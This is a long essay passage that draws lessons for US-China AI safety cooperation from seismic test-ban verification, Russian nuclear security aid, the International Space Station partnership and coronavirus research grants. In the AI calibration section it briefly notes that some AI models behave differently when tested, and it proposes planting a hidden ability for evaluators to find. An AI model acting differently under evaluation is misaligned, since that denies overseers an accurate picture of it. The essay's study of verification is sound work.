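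One explosion could not calibrate the whole Soviet site, because the rock varies within it. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1989) compared seismic readings with yields that the Soviet Union had published and found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units between two parts of the Shagan River testing area. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, that difference would make one explosion look about one and a half times as large as another of equal yield. CORRTEX also could not measure a secret test, because the visitors had to know where to drill.

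The experiment made the treaty acceptable. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed both kinds of measurement for larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it came into force in December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American teams never used their new rights there.

Later evidence has mostly supported the Soviet position. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a new analysis of the Semipalatinsk recordings very closely matches the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s. Russia supplied those yields itself, but the recordings came from stations around the world. A few tests may have slightly exceeded 150 kilotons, but the estimates of 300 or 400 kilotons almost certainly came from using the wrong formula.

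### From data trials to a worldwide network

The threshold treaty involved two states and two main test sites, but a complete ban would have to cover the whole world, including countries with no seismologists able to check an accusation themselves. Experts had been preparing for that since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Its members, who came from East, West and non-aligned countries, worked on how states could exchange seismic data and left the decision on whether to ban testing to diplomats.

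The group learned mainly by running trials. In 1984, stations in 37 countries sent basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was, over the network that weather services use. In 1991 the participants also exchanged full recordings, which allow other analysts to repeat the measurements instead of taking them on trust. Four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, processed the results. A third trial, which began in 1995 with a single international centre in Virginia, became the model for the permanent system.

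The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismometers measure vibrations in the ground, other instruments detect sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and the remaining stations sample the air for radioactive particles. Most of the network is now working. Host states run the stations on their territory and send the data to a centre in Vienna, and every signatory can receive the raw data and the centre's analysis.

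The centre locates and describes suspicious events, but the treaty leaves member states to judge whether somebody has tested a bomb. This keeps the technical staff out of some political fights. A government that doubts the centre's analysis can give the same recordings to its own experts, whereas Moscow had no such access to Washington's calculations in the 1980s.

The Soviet Union built observatories at Borovoye, Kurchatov, Aktyubinsk and Makanchi to monitor other countries' nuclear tests. Borovoye recorded American explosions in Nevada from about 10,000 kilometres away. All four observatories passed to Kazakhstan in 1994, according to the Institute of Geophysical Research's *Observation network*, and they now contribute to the international system.

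Because host countries run the monitoring stations, they can stop sending data. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian military site killed five nuclear specialists, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. Data from Chinese stations also stopped for some months in 2018 and 2019, and American officials later cited this as one of their reasons for suspecting China's testing programme. Stations in neighbouring countries keep recording during such gaps, which limits the damage. Their records could also contradict a host that sent false data.

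The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which had a yield of less than a kiloton. Very small explosions are harder to detect, especially if a state sets one off in a large underground cavity, which can make the signal up to 70 times weaker. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring works anyway because the signatories pay for it and use the data.

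### Calibrating tests of AI

American and Chinese AI testers could follow the same order of work as the seismologists. Before two laboratories argue about whether a model is dangerous, they should test the same model and see how much their results differ, as AI testers' results already do in some cases. The comparison would work best with a known answer, as in a calibration shot. A neutral laboratory could train a harmless hidden ability into an openly available model and ask both sides to find it. If only one succeeded, the other would learn of a weakness in its methods, and neither would have exposed a secret system.

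Such a calibration would be less complete than the one at Semipalatinsk, because the treaty limited a single quantity, while an AI model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, which rock does not. The two sides would need to repeat the exercise as models and testing methods changed.

The larger difference is that an explosion sends a signal abroad whether or not the state responsible cooperates. A seismic array in Norway easily recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. An AI training run need not produce any comparable signal. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so satellites may find the data centre, but neither reveals which model the computers are training or what it can do. Researchers are working on ways to verify this, mostly through some access to the chips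 or the data centre. Laboratories, however well calibrated, can test only the models they are given, and a government may not know that its rival has trained a dangerous one. The United States, by contrast, could know that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and argue only about its size.

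## Nuclear security: helping a rival guard its own weapons

Seismologists could measure a Soviet nuclear explosion from another continent, but no instrument abroad could show whether a Russian plutonium storeroom had a working lock. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States spent more than $2 billion helping Russia guard its nuclear warheads and the uranium and plutonium it could use to make more, while Russia kept sole control of them all. This was close to parallel work, except that the United States also paid for much of Russia's share.

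### Locks on the bomb

A much cheaper kind of help came thirty years earlier. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, some of which were meant for allied forces to use.

Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The best-known public disclosure was a speech in Michigan in December 1962, in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the purpose of the locks only in general terms, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Officials withheld the codes and the details of how a lock connected to the warhead. Bucknall and colleagues think the sharing was possible because early locks were simple enough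 to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Later locks were built deep into the warhead's electronics and would have been much harder to explain safely.

The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its own weapons, but that is weak evidence that it used the American idea. Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of their own officers, and they had long relied on special units to guard the warheads, so they might well have invented the locks anyway. Washington had no way to check whether the Soviets had used its idea, but it had given away very little by sharing it. An AI developer that finds a better way to protect its models from theft could likewise publish the method without being able to check whether rivals use it, provided that the description does not help thieves.

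### How the laboratories began

In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories visited the American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Later that month the American directors, Siegfried Hecker and John Nuckolls, flew to Sarov and Snezhinsk, closed cities that Soviet maps had left out. Some of the scientists already knew each other from the joint nuclear tests of 1988.

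The Americans and Russians began with physics, running joint experiments in Sarov in 1993 on using explosives to produce strong magnetic fields. The subject suited both sides because Russian specialists were very good at it and could teach the Americans, who then had a reason to be there other than inspecting the place.

The official programme was moving more slowly. Congress had created it at the end of 1991, and it became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it. The Pentagon ran it, and Russia's atomic energy ministry was reluctant to let Pentagon staff near its uranium and plutonium. In 1994 the American laboratories took up the problem themselves, signing contracts directly with Russian institutes, whose own staff did much of the design and installation. This laboratory-to-laboratory programme later merged into a larger one that the US Energy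 Department set up in 1995.

The help was urgently needed. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, heavy surveillance of workers and harsh punishment more than on counting the material. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. He knew the institute wrote off small processing losses, and its books showed nothing missing. Police caught him by chance when they arrested some of his neighbours for stealing batteries.

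### What the money bought

Most of the figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its main reports on this work are *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) and two titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007 and 2020).

The Energy Department improved security at most buildings in two stages. "Rapid" upgrades took 6 to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and put seals on containers, and the site adopted a rule that two people be present whenever anyone handled the material. "Comprehensive" upgrades took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and a computerised inventory. The inventory was the best defence against a thief like the one at Luch, but it was usually added only in the second stage.

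Between 1993 and 2006 the department spent about $1.3 billion securing nuclear material, mostly in Russia. Over roughly the same period, the department and the Pentagon spent another $920 million to protect warheads by improving security at 62 sites and providing safer railcars. The table shows progress at the Russian buildings that held nuclear material.

| Type of site | Fully upgraded, January 2003 | Reported "secured", September 2006 |
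|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons complex | 14 of 133 | 92 of 124 |
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | 85 of 110 | 68 of 71 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The earlier count includes alarm stations, and in the later one the department called a building "secured" once it had received the rapid upgrades. GAO pointed out that 51 of the 92 buildings in the weapons complex were still waiting for the remaining upgrades, so only 41 were finished in 2006.

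The amount of material protected is also uncertain. In 2003 it was about 228 tonnes, or 38% of an estimated 600 tonnes. The department told GAO that the 600-tonne estimate was too low, which would mean that less than 38% was protected. By 2006 the department reported that about 300 tonnes were protected in Russia and the other former Soviet states. A bomb needs as little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, so even a small unprotected share mattered.

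### Paying for buildings one may not enter

Most of the material was in the weapons complex, and in early 2003 the Energy Department still could not enter 74% of the buildings there. It wanted access to confirm what each building held, design a suitable security system, and check that contractors had installed it and guards were using it. Russia refused, citing national security. The concern had some basis, because knowing where the cameras and guards are would help an intruder get past them.

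Because some buildings were closed to the Americans, most of the department's spending on nuclear material in 2001 and 2002 went to work other than securing buildings, such as maintaining equipment it had already installed and drafting regulations. This work was useful but did little to protect the plutonium in the closed buildings.

The Pentagon sent equipment to Russian sites it could not visit, with poor results. From 1997 it supplied 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead storage sites at 52 locations. By the end of 2002 the Russian defence ministry reported having put up about a third of it. The Russian Navy, by contrast, had asked for help with its warheads in 1998 and worked closely with the Energy Department, which improved security at 33 of 36 planned sites in about four years. Washington then stopped further help at many of these sites. New American guidelines in January 2003 generally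 ruled out aid to bases with deployed weapons, because better security might also make Russia's forces more capable.

Accepting help can also mean admitting to a secret programme. The Pentagon paid for three fences around the buildings at Vector, the Siberian centre that keeps Russia's smallpox virus. But Russia's health ministry kept American staff out of five of its other sites. Pentagon officials told GAO that the ministry feared taking part would be an admission that the sites had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Access to chemical weapons depots was much easier because Russia had already declared that stockpile and let in international inspectors. An AI laboratory that asked a rival for help containing a dangerous model would likewise have to admit that it had one.

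A meeting between Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin in Bratislava in February 2005 led Russia to offer access to 15 more warhead sites. But Russia never opened the two plants where it assembles and dismantles warheads, which American officials believed held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material. In November 2004 the Americans had shown senior Russian officials around Pantex, the equivalent plant in Texas, but Russia did not return the invitation. It also turned down help that required no access, so fear of inspection cannot have been its only reason for refusing.

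### Assurance without full access

Where staff could not go in, they needed some other evidence that the work was real. Each method had its own weakness.

- **Photographs and video.** Russian staff could photograph a new door or alarm panel. A picture shows that the equipment exists, but not that it works or even, unless it includes something recognisable, that it is in the right building.
- **Remote cameras.** By 2007, remote video monitoring had allowed work to go ahead at some sensitive buildings that American teams had previously been unable to enter. Cameras can show whether people are following the rules over time, but only in the places where the host allows them.
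- **Sampling.** Visitors inspect a few buildings and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a site has 20 buildings and the work is bad in four. If the visitors pick five at random, they have about a 72% chance of finding at least one bad building. If only one building is bad, the chance falls to 25%.
- **Russian certification.** A site director can sign a statement that the work is finished. This costs little and gives the payer a named person to hold responsible, but it is still the host's word.

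Sampling works only if the visitors choose the buildings and the host learns of the choice too late to prepare. The smallpox programme's sampling was weaker because vaccine producers chose which batches to send for testing.

Certification had another meaning in Russia, where equipment needed an official certificate before a nuclear site could legally use it. At eight sites, American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material did not have one. The certificate did not show whether the equipment had been installed properly, but without it the Russian government might refuse to pay for maintenance.

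None of these methods helps for long unless someone keeps checking. In 2001 GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* recommended long-term monitoring of the installed systems, and the Energy Department responded with joint American and Russian visits. The department had finished its upgrades at one site in 1998, but Russia kept the department's staff out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in severe disrepair, and fixing it cost the United States about $800,000.

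### Upkeep and the end of the work

Congress wanted Russia to take over paying for the systems by 2013, and later moved the deadline to 2018. Russia was slow to take over. GAO's March 2003 testimony *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the Energy Department planned to spend another $171 million because Russia had not paid for operation and maintenance. In 2006 the deputy head of Rosatom, the successor to the atomic energy ministry, said that Russia no longer needed American help. But staff at three of the four civilian institutes that GAO's auditors visited around that time worried about how they would pay for maintenance.

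In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's actions in Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation. At least 10 of the 11 national-level nuclear security projects were complete or mostly complete. Progress at individual sites varied much more. At one site, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were only partly installed, and the Americans never learned whether Russia finished the work.

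The Energy Department's teams had also rated how well each of 25 sites could maintain its systems. Between GAO's 2010 audit and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. The teams were judging the results of their own work, but the improvement is more believable because they also recorded many problems, including slow guard forces and too little testing.

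Some of the work survived. American specialists continued to advise Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, and gave technical support on 11 regulations, but they could not tell whether nuclear sites followed them. Since the 2015 budget, Congress had largely banned new spending on nuclear security in Russia, and by early 2020 no energy secretary had used the power to waive the ban. Independent experts thought that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against intruders but were neglecting the risk of theft by their own staff. Russia refused to let the auditors interview its officials, so this assessment is an informed guess from the American side.

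### Who answered for failure

The agreement that governed Cooperative Threat Reduction protected the United States and its contractors from most claims for damage in Russia. Contractors might not have gone to Russia without this protection, but Russian officials disliked carrying the risk of other people's mistakes. The agreement expired in June 2013, and the remaining work continued under a different one. No large theft from an upgraded building is known, so nobody had to decide whether American equipment or Russian guards were at fault for one.

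The arguments over who was at fault were mostly about money. In 2005 American prosecutors charged Yevgeny Adamov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, with diverting up to $9 million of American nuclear safety aid. Switzerland sent him to Russia, so no American court tried the case. The Pentagon also spent about $95 million on a Siberian plant to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. The two sums total less than 2% of the $6.4 billion that Congress had authorised for all such programmes by 2003. Other losses may have gone undiscovered, but unused fencing and broken alarms look like a bigger problem than theft.

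### Did personal ties make it work?

Hecker thinks that working together built enough trust for American and Russian scientists to take on sensitive problems. Scientists from both countries describe how this happened in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume history of the cooperation that he edited. He directed one of the laboratories, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the early history supports him. The laboratories gained access to closed cities while the official programme was struggling to start, and reciprocal visits let Russian specialists see how American sites guarded against theft by insiders.

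Russia's poverty also helped cooperation. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the Snezhinsk laboratory, killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. People in that position had good reason to welcome American contracts, whatever they thought of the Americans. As the Russian economy recovered, Moscow became less willing to accept aid. Friendship between scientists did not get the Americans into the two warhead plants, and it could not stop the Russian government from ending the work in 2014.

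Personal ties therefore explain best how quickly and how well people worked once both governments had given permission. They explain much less about which buildings Russia opened or how long the programme lasted. The upkeep problem had more to do with budgets, which scientists had little control over.

The American laboratories tried something similar with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories grew in the 1990s but ended late in the decade, as the United States accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two governments later opened a nuclear security training centre together near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official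 engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but they have no authority to open storage sites or pay for security improvements.

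## The International Space Station: shared machinery and disputes over fault

When Russia ended most nuclear security work with the United States in 2014, it kept the equipment and gave up little that it needed immediately. Neither country could leave the International Space Station so easily. The station has an American and a Russian segment, and each needs the other to keep working. This is an unusually strong form of split work, although the crews also work as one team. Canada, Japan and 11 European countries are also partners, but the main disputes over fault have been between the United States and Russia.

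### The docking of 1975

The United States and the Soviet Union first joined spacecraft on 17 July 1975, when an Apollo docked with a Soyuz. The ships stayed together for nearly two days, and the three astronauts and two cosmonauts carried out five joint experiments, according to NASA.

According to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), American diplomats and intelligence officials warned the first NASA delegation to Moscow, in 1970, that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse to cooperate. Instead, engineers from both countries formed joint working groups, each assigned a subject such as communications or docking. Progress was slow. At a session in Houston in July 1972, the American chairman of one group noted that he couldn't trust the translations, and the communications engineers found diagrams and pictures very useful.

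In earlier docking systems, an active ship pushed a probe into a cone on a passive one. Neither the Americans nor the Soviets wanted the passive role. The American engineer Caldwell Johnson and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, worked out a design in which both ships carried matching rings with guide plates, and either ring could extend and capture the other. Each country built its own version to a common specification. Apollo took the active role in the first docking, and Soyuz took it in the second, two days later. The design also allowed any two ships with such rings to rescue each other's crews.

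The project made both sides talk about their accidents. Three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971 when a valve opened during their return and let out the cabin's air. NASA wanted to know the cause before its astronauts entered a Soyuz, and Soviet engineers explained the failure and what they had changed. In April 1975, three months before the joint flight, another Soyuz crew made an emergency landing after their rocket failed. Soviet officials told NASA within days and said the joint mission would use a newer model of the rocket. The Americans had already published detailed investigations of the Apollo 1 fire and the Apollo 13 explosion, so the Soviets knew far more about American failures than they revealed about their own. They still disclosed enough for NASA to go ahead, though NASA could not inspect the failed rocket.

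### How the station divides the work

The United States invited Russia into its station project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries. The main division of labour is as follows.

| Function | American segment | Russian segment |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large solar arrays supply most of the station's power, including some for the Russian side | Small arrays of its own |
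| Pointing the station | Heavy gyroscopes, which need no fuel | Thrusters, which take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit |
| Staying in orbit | Occasional boosts from visiting cargo ships in recent years | Most boosts, from Russian engines and Progress cargo ships |
| Carrying crews | Space Shuttle until 2011, SpaceX's Dragon since 2020 | Soyuz throughout |

Crew transport shows how the dependence shifted. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Soyuz kept the station staffed for more than two years. Between the Shuttle's retirement and Dragon's first crewed flight, Soyuz was NASA's only way to send people up, and Russia eventually charged more than $80 million a seat. The two agencies now exchange seats without payment, so each Soyuz normally carries an American and each Dragon a Russian. The station needs at least one person from each agency on board, and the exchange ensures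 this even if one of the spacecraft cannot fly.

The country that built a module did not always own it. A Moscow factory built the first module, Zarya, and a Russian rocket launched it in November 1998, but NASA paid for it through Boeing and the United States owns it. Russia owns the next Russian-built module, Zvezda, which contains crew quarters and engines. Zvezda reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late because the Russian government had not paid for it on time. NASA was worried enough to have a substitute control module built in the United States, but never needed to launch it.

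Each partner also checks its own hardware. Boeing and NASA certify the structure of the American segment, while NASA relies on Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, to certify the Russian one. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) reports that NASA officials were confident in the Russian process. A Russian mistake could still kill American astronauts, so NASA has good reason to see the evidence for itself.

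### Giving up claims for damage

The partners signed an intergovernmental agreement in January 1998 that gives each of them control over the parts it registers and over its own nationals on board. Article 16 of the agreement, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, publishes, contains a cross-waiver of liability. Each partner state gives up all claims against the others, and against their contractors and staff, for damage arising from station work. It must also require its own contractors and users to sign matching waivers, so they cannot sue instead.

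In July 2021 the thrusters of a newly arrived Russian module, Nauka, fired by mistake and turned the station about one and a half times. Nobody was hurt. If the strain had damaged an American solar array, the United States would have paid for the repair, even though the fault was Russian, because each partner on the station mostly bears its own losses. Nuclear law, by contrast, usually makes the plant's operator pay. The station's rule gives the partners much less reason to argue over money, and an engineer can admit a mistake without exposing the agency to a large claim.

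The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property disputes, or claims by injured people and the families of the dead. It also does not bind countries outside the partnership, which could still claim compensation under international space law if part of the station fell on them. A joint AI testing scheme could adopt a similar waiver for damage to the participants' own computers, but most victims of a serious AI accident would be outside the agreement.

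The exception for wilful misconduct also makes the difference between an accident and sabotage legally important. Russian officials raised exactly that question in 2018.

### The hole in the Soyuz

On the night of 29 August 2018, flight controllers noticed that the station was slowly losing air. The crew traced the leak to a hole about 2 millimetres wide in a docked Soyuz and sealed it with epoxy. The marks around it looked like drill marks. Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of Roscosmos, said that somebody with an unsteady hand had made the hole, either on the ground or deliberately in space.

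Within two weeks, Russian media claimed that investigators were considering whether Americans had drilled the hole to get a sick crewmate home early. The station's American commander, Andrew Feustel, said the crew had nothing to do with it. The heads of the two agencies then agreed to say no more until the investigation ended. In December, two cosmonauts cut into the ship's outer insulation during a spacewalk and took samples. The damaged section burned up later that month, as that part of a Soyuz always does on the way home, so nobody can examine it again.

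Roscosmos never published its findings. Rogozin said in 2019 that his agency knew what had happened but would not disclose it. In August 2021, two weeks after the Nauka accident, the Russian state news agency TASS quoted an unnamed source who accused astronaut Serena Auñón-Chancellor of drilling the hole during a psychological crisis. The same article responded to American criticism of Nauka, which suggests the accusation was meant to deflect blame. NASA's leaders publicly defended her and said the accusation was not credible. NASA reportedly knew where its astronauts had been when the leak began, and none had been near the Soyuz.

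A mistake on the ground is the more likely explanation. A worker could have drilled in the wrong place and filled the hole with glue, which then dried out and failed after almost three months in space. Russia had the ship's factory records and the samples, so NASA could defend its crew but could not prove what had happened.

The two agencies handled another failure from the same period much better. On 11 October 2018 a Soyuz rocket failed minutes after launch, and its American and Russian crew landed safely in their capsule. Roscosmos announced within three weeks that workers had damaged a sensor while assembling the rocket, and NASA put an astronaut on the next crewed Soyuz in December. Russia had a strong reason to find and admit the fault quickly because both countries needed the rocket to fly again, whereas they could keep operating the station without a published explanation of the hole.

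### Two views of the same leak

The longest dispute concerns a small tunnel connecting the end of Zvezda to a docking port for Progress cargo ships. The tunnel has been losing air since September 2019. The crew found the first crack, about 4 centimetres long, in October 2020, and cosmonauts have been finding and sealing leaks ever since. Zvezda's basic structure dates from 1985, according to Naked Science's *В NASA предсказали будущее российского модуля МКС* (2026).

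The leak rate rose in February 2024 and reached a record in April of about 3.7 pounds (1.7 kilograms) of air a day. NASA then gave the leak the maximum score for both likelihood and severity in its risk system. *Top 'safety risk' for the ISS is a leak* (2024) reports that later repairs cut the rate by roughly a third. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA and Roscosmos shared metal samples, welds and investigation reports but had not agreed on when the leak would become unacceptable. Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch in time, but that assurance meant little without an agreed threshold, since each agency could have a different moment in mind.

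Permanently closing the tunnel would isolate the leak, but the station would lose one of its cargo ports and need more fuel to hold its position. Roscosmos would therefore lose more from excessive caution than NASA would.

A joint commission of American and Russian advisers on station safety met in Moscow in September 2024. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., Russia Disagree on Causes, Risks of Leaks on ISS* (2024) reports the disagreement as described by Bob Cabana, the former astronaut who led the American side. Russian engineers blamed metal fatigue from tiny vibrations and thought a catastrophic break-up of the tunnel was unrealistic. NASA suspected a combination of causes, including pressure, the metal's surroundings and leftover stress in the metal, and feared a catastrophic failure. Neither side could prove its case to the other. The commission recommended bringing in outside experts from universities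 or industry. NASA had done so by November, but Cabana was still waiting for Russia to do the same.

In the meantime, the two agencies adopted a rule that did not require them to agree on the cause. Whenever cosmonauts open the tunnel, the crew closes the hatch between the Russian and American segments, with NASA's astronauts on the American side. This protects the astronauts, whose agency considers the danger serious, and lets the cosmonauts keep working.

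By March 2026 the leaks had stopped, and engineers had narrowed the causes to fatigue from pump vibrations and cracking caused partly by the tunnel's environment. SpaceNews' *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks* reports that the engineers still disagreed about how serious the consequences could be. In August 2025 the agencies had signed a protocol to keep the tunnel at lower pressure when it was not in use, but Cabana said that this was "not always being adhered to", and NASA could measure the breach but had no power to stop it.

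The leak returned in May, according to the Russian news site The Insider, and in the first week of June it increased to two pounds a day. Roscosmos decided to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack, but NASA thought the cut could put the structure at greater risk. On 5 June NASA ordered five of the seven people on board into the docked Dragon, ready to leave, including a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had flown up on it. The other two cosmonauts stayed to do the repair, but Roscosmos called it off within hours and took more measurements instead. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air Leak* (2026) points out that Roscosmos's public statement mentioned NASA astronauts moving to Dragon but left out Fedyaev.

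Unnamed NASA officials later told the American journalist Eric Berger that they had threatened the move in advance to show the world that they disagreed, and that Roscosmos had not cared. Naked Science, a Russian website, trusts Berger to report his sources accurately but warns that the officials might have been using him. The officials' account is one-sided, but the timing suggests that the order to shelter affected the Russian decision.

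The same officials said in the autumn that Roscosmos had agreed to stop sending people into the tunnel. Its head, Dmitry Bakanov, denied on 29 October that the agency was mothballing anything. According to Kommersant, his deputy, Sergei Krikalev, said that the tunnel was at 200–250 millimetres of mercury, between a quarter and a third of normal pressure, and could still be used to transfer fuel and adjust the orbit. Both accounts may be partly right, since cargo ships can refuel the station without anyone opening the hatch. On 26 November the next Progress docked at a different module, Rassvet, which usually receives Soyuz crews, although it was Zvezda's turn, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. Russia seems to be using the tunnel less, as NASA wanted, without admitting that NASA was right.

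### Did dependence build trust?

The partnership survived two breaks between the governments. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contact with Russia but exempted the station. Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, joked that the Americans could reach it by trampoline. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he asked who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe. That July, his successor at Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave after 2024. But the agencies signed their agreement to exchange seats that same month, and in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

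Cooperation on the station continued for reasons beyond friendly relations among engineers. Europe and Russia also had experienced joint teams working on a Mars rover, but the European Space Agency ended that cooperation in 2022. The rover was still on the ground and could wait for a new lander, whereas the station had people on board and neither government could run it alone. Russia also had no other station for its cosmonauts, so leaving would have more or less ended its human spaceflight programme.

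Working together did build some trust. William Shepherd, the station's first commander, told Congress in written testimony in 2021 that thirty years earlier it would have been "unthinkable" for an American to command Russian state property worth billions of roubles. When a docked Soyuz lost its coolant in December 2022, the agencies quickly agreed to send up an empty replacement. An American and two Russians had their return delayed and spent just over a year in orbit. It helped that a tiny meteoroid or piece of debris had probably caused the damage, so neither side had to accept blame.

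This trust between operators had little influence on the rest of the Russian state. In November 2021 the Russian military blew up one of its own satellites in a test, despite the risk to the two cosmonauts aboard the station. The test created at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the station's crew had to shelter in their ships.

Both countries have also tried to reduce their dependence on each other. NASA first planned to bring the station down with three Russian Progress ships, but these would not have given enough control. In 2024 it ordered a special vehicle from SpaceX for $843 million. The plan still needs two Progress ships, so even a safe end to the partnership depends on Russian help. An uncontrolled fall could drop parts of the 420-tonne station on a populated area. The partners have not settled when operations will end. Bakanov said in October 2026, according to Komsomolskaya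 Pravda, that the Americans had asked to move the date from 2028 to 2030.

Dependence therefore mainly made it hard to leave. It gave the engineers time to build trust in routine work, but after crews had lived together in orbit for 26 years, the engineers still could not agree whether one tunnel was safe.

The United States has no comparable tie with China in space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress approves it or the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology. China built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews there almost continuously since 2021. AI is closer to this situation than to the shared station, because each country can build, run and test its models without the other. The two governments could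 deliberately create a dependence, for instance by giving each country's laboratories a veto over the other's releases, but it is hard to imagine either agreeing to that. Both sides could therefore easily leave an AI safety agreement, so it would have to be worth keeping for each of them.

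## Coronavirus research: shared work that ended in blame

Cooperation between the United States and China on infectious disease was also easy to leave. The two countries built it up after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and had dismantled most of it by 2025. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, where a Chinese laboratory had been studying bat coronaviruses partly with American money. WHO estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people.

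Nobody has established how the virus first infected a human. It may have jumped from an animal, as the SARS virus did, or somebody may have caught it during research, either in a laboratory or while collecting samples. Most of the evidence that could settle the question is in China, and the shared projects had given foreign researchers very little of it.

### American staff in Beijing

China concealed the early spread of SARS, which killed almost 800 people worldwide. Afterwards, China was more open to help. The American CDC placed staff in Beijing, some of them inside its counterpart, China CDC. In 2005 the two countries' health ministries set up a joint programme on new infections. American advisers helped train field epidemiologists, who go to outbreaks and trace their source. The two agencies also worked together on influenza surveillance, and by the end of the decade China's network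 had grown to more than 400 laboratories.

This joint work seemed to help in March 2013, when a bird flu called H7N9 began infecting people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published its genome on the day the government announced the first cases, and the American CDC had a sample within two weeks. But by 2018, according to The New York Times, China had held back newer H7N9 samples for more than a year.

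The American presence was shrinking too. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017. One of those who left was Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who trained Chinese investigators inside China CDC. She went home in July 2019, after learning that the US government would stop funding her post that September.

A trainer whose former students were investigating the Wuhan outbreak might have heard about it some days before the public did. She probably could not have done much more. In early January 2020, the US health department offered to send CDC specialists, but China did not accept. Americans joined a mission of 25 experts that WHO and China ran in mid-February, but its purpose was to study the spread of the disease and the Chinese response, not the origin of the virus.

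### Who reported to whom in the bat virus grant

In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awarded a six-year, $3.7 million grant to find out which bat coronaviruses might infect people. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, managed the project. The Wuhan Institute of Virology received about $600,000 to do part of the sampling and laboratory work. This was split work, since no American team repeated the Wuhan institute's experiments.

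The fullest account of how the grant operated is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The Wuhan laboratory reported to EcoHealth, and EcoHealth reported to NIH, which had no direct relationship with the laboratory. EcoHealth's staff met the Wuhan team in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, while NIH relied mainly on written reports.

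The sensitive experiments involved chimeric viruses, which scientists make by combining parts of different coronaviruses. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses, meaning experiments likely to make them more harmful or easier to spread. In May 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the grant included such work. EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that the viruses would be dangerous, and promised to stop work and tell NIH immediately if one grew much better than expected. NIH accepted this and later made the grant conditional on being notified if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain.

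EcoHealth had therefore proposed the safeguard that would require it to stop its own project. The safeguard could also work only if the laboratory told EcoHealth about a worrying result and EcoHealth then told NIH.

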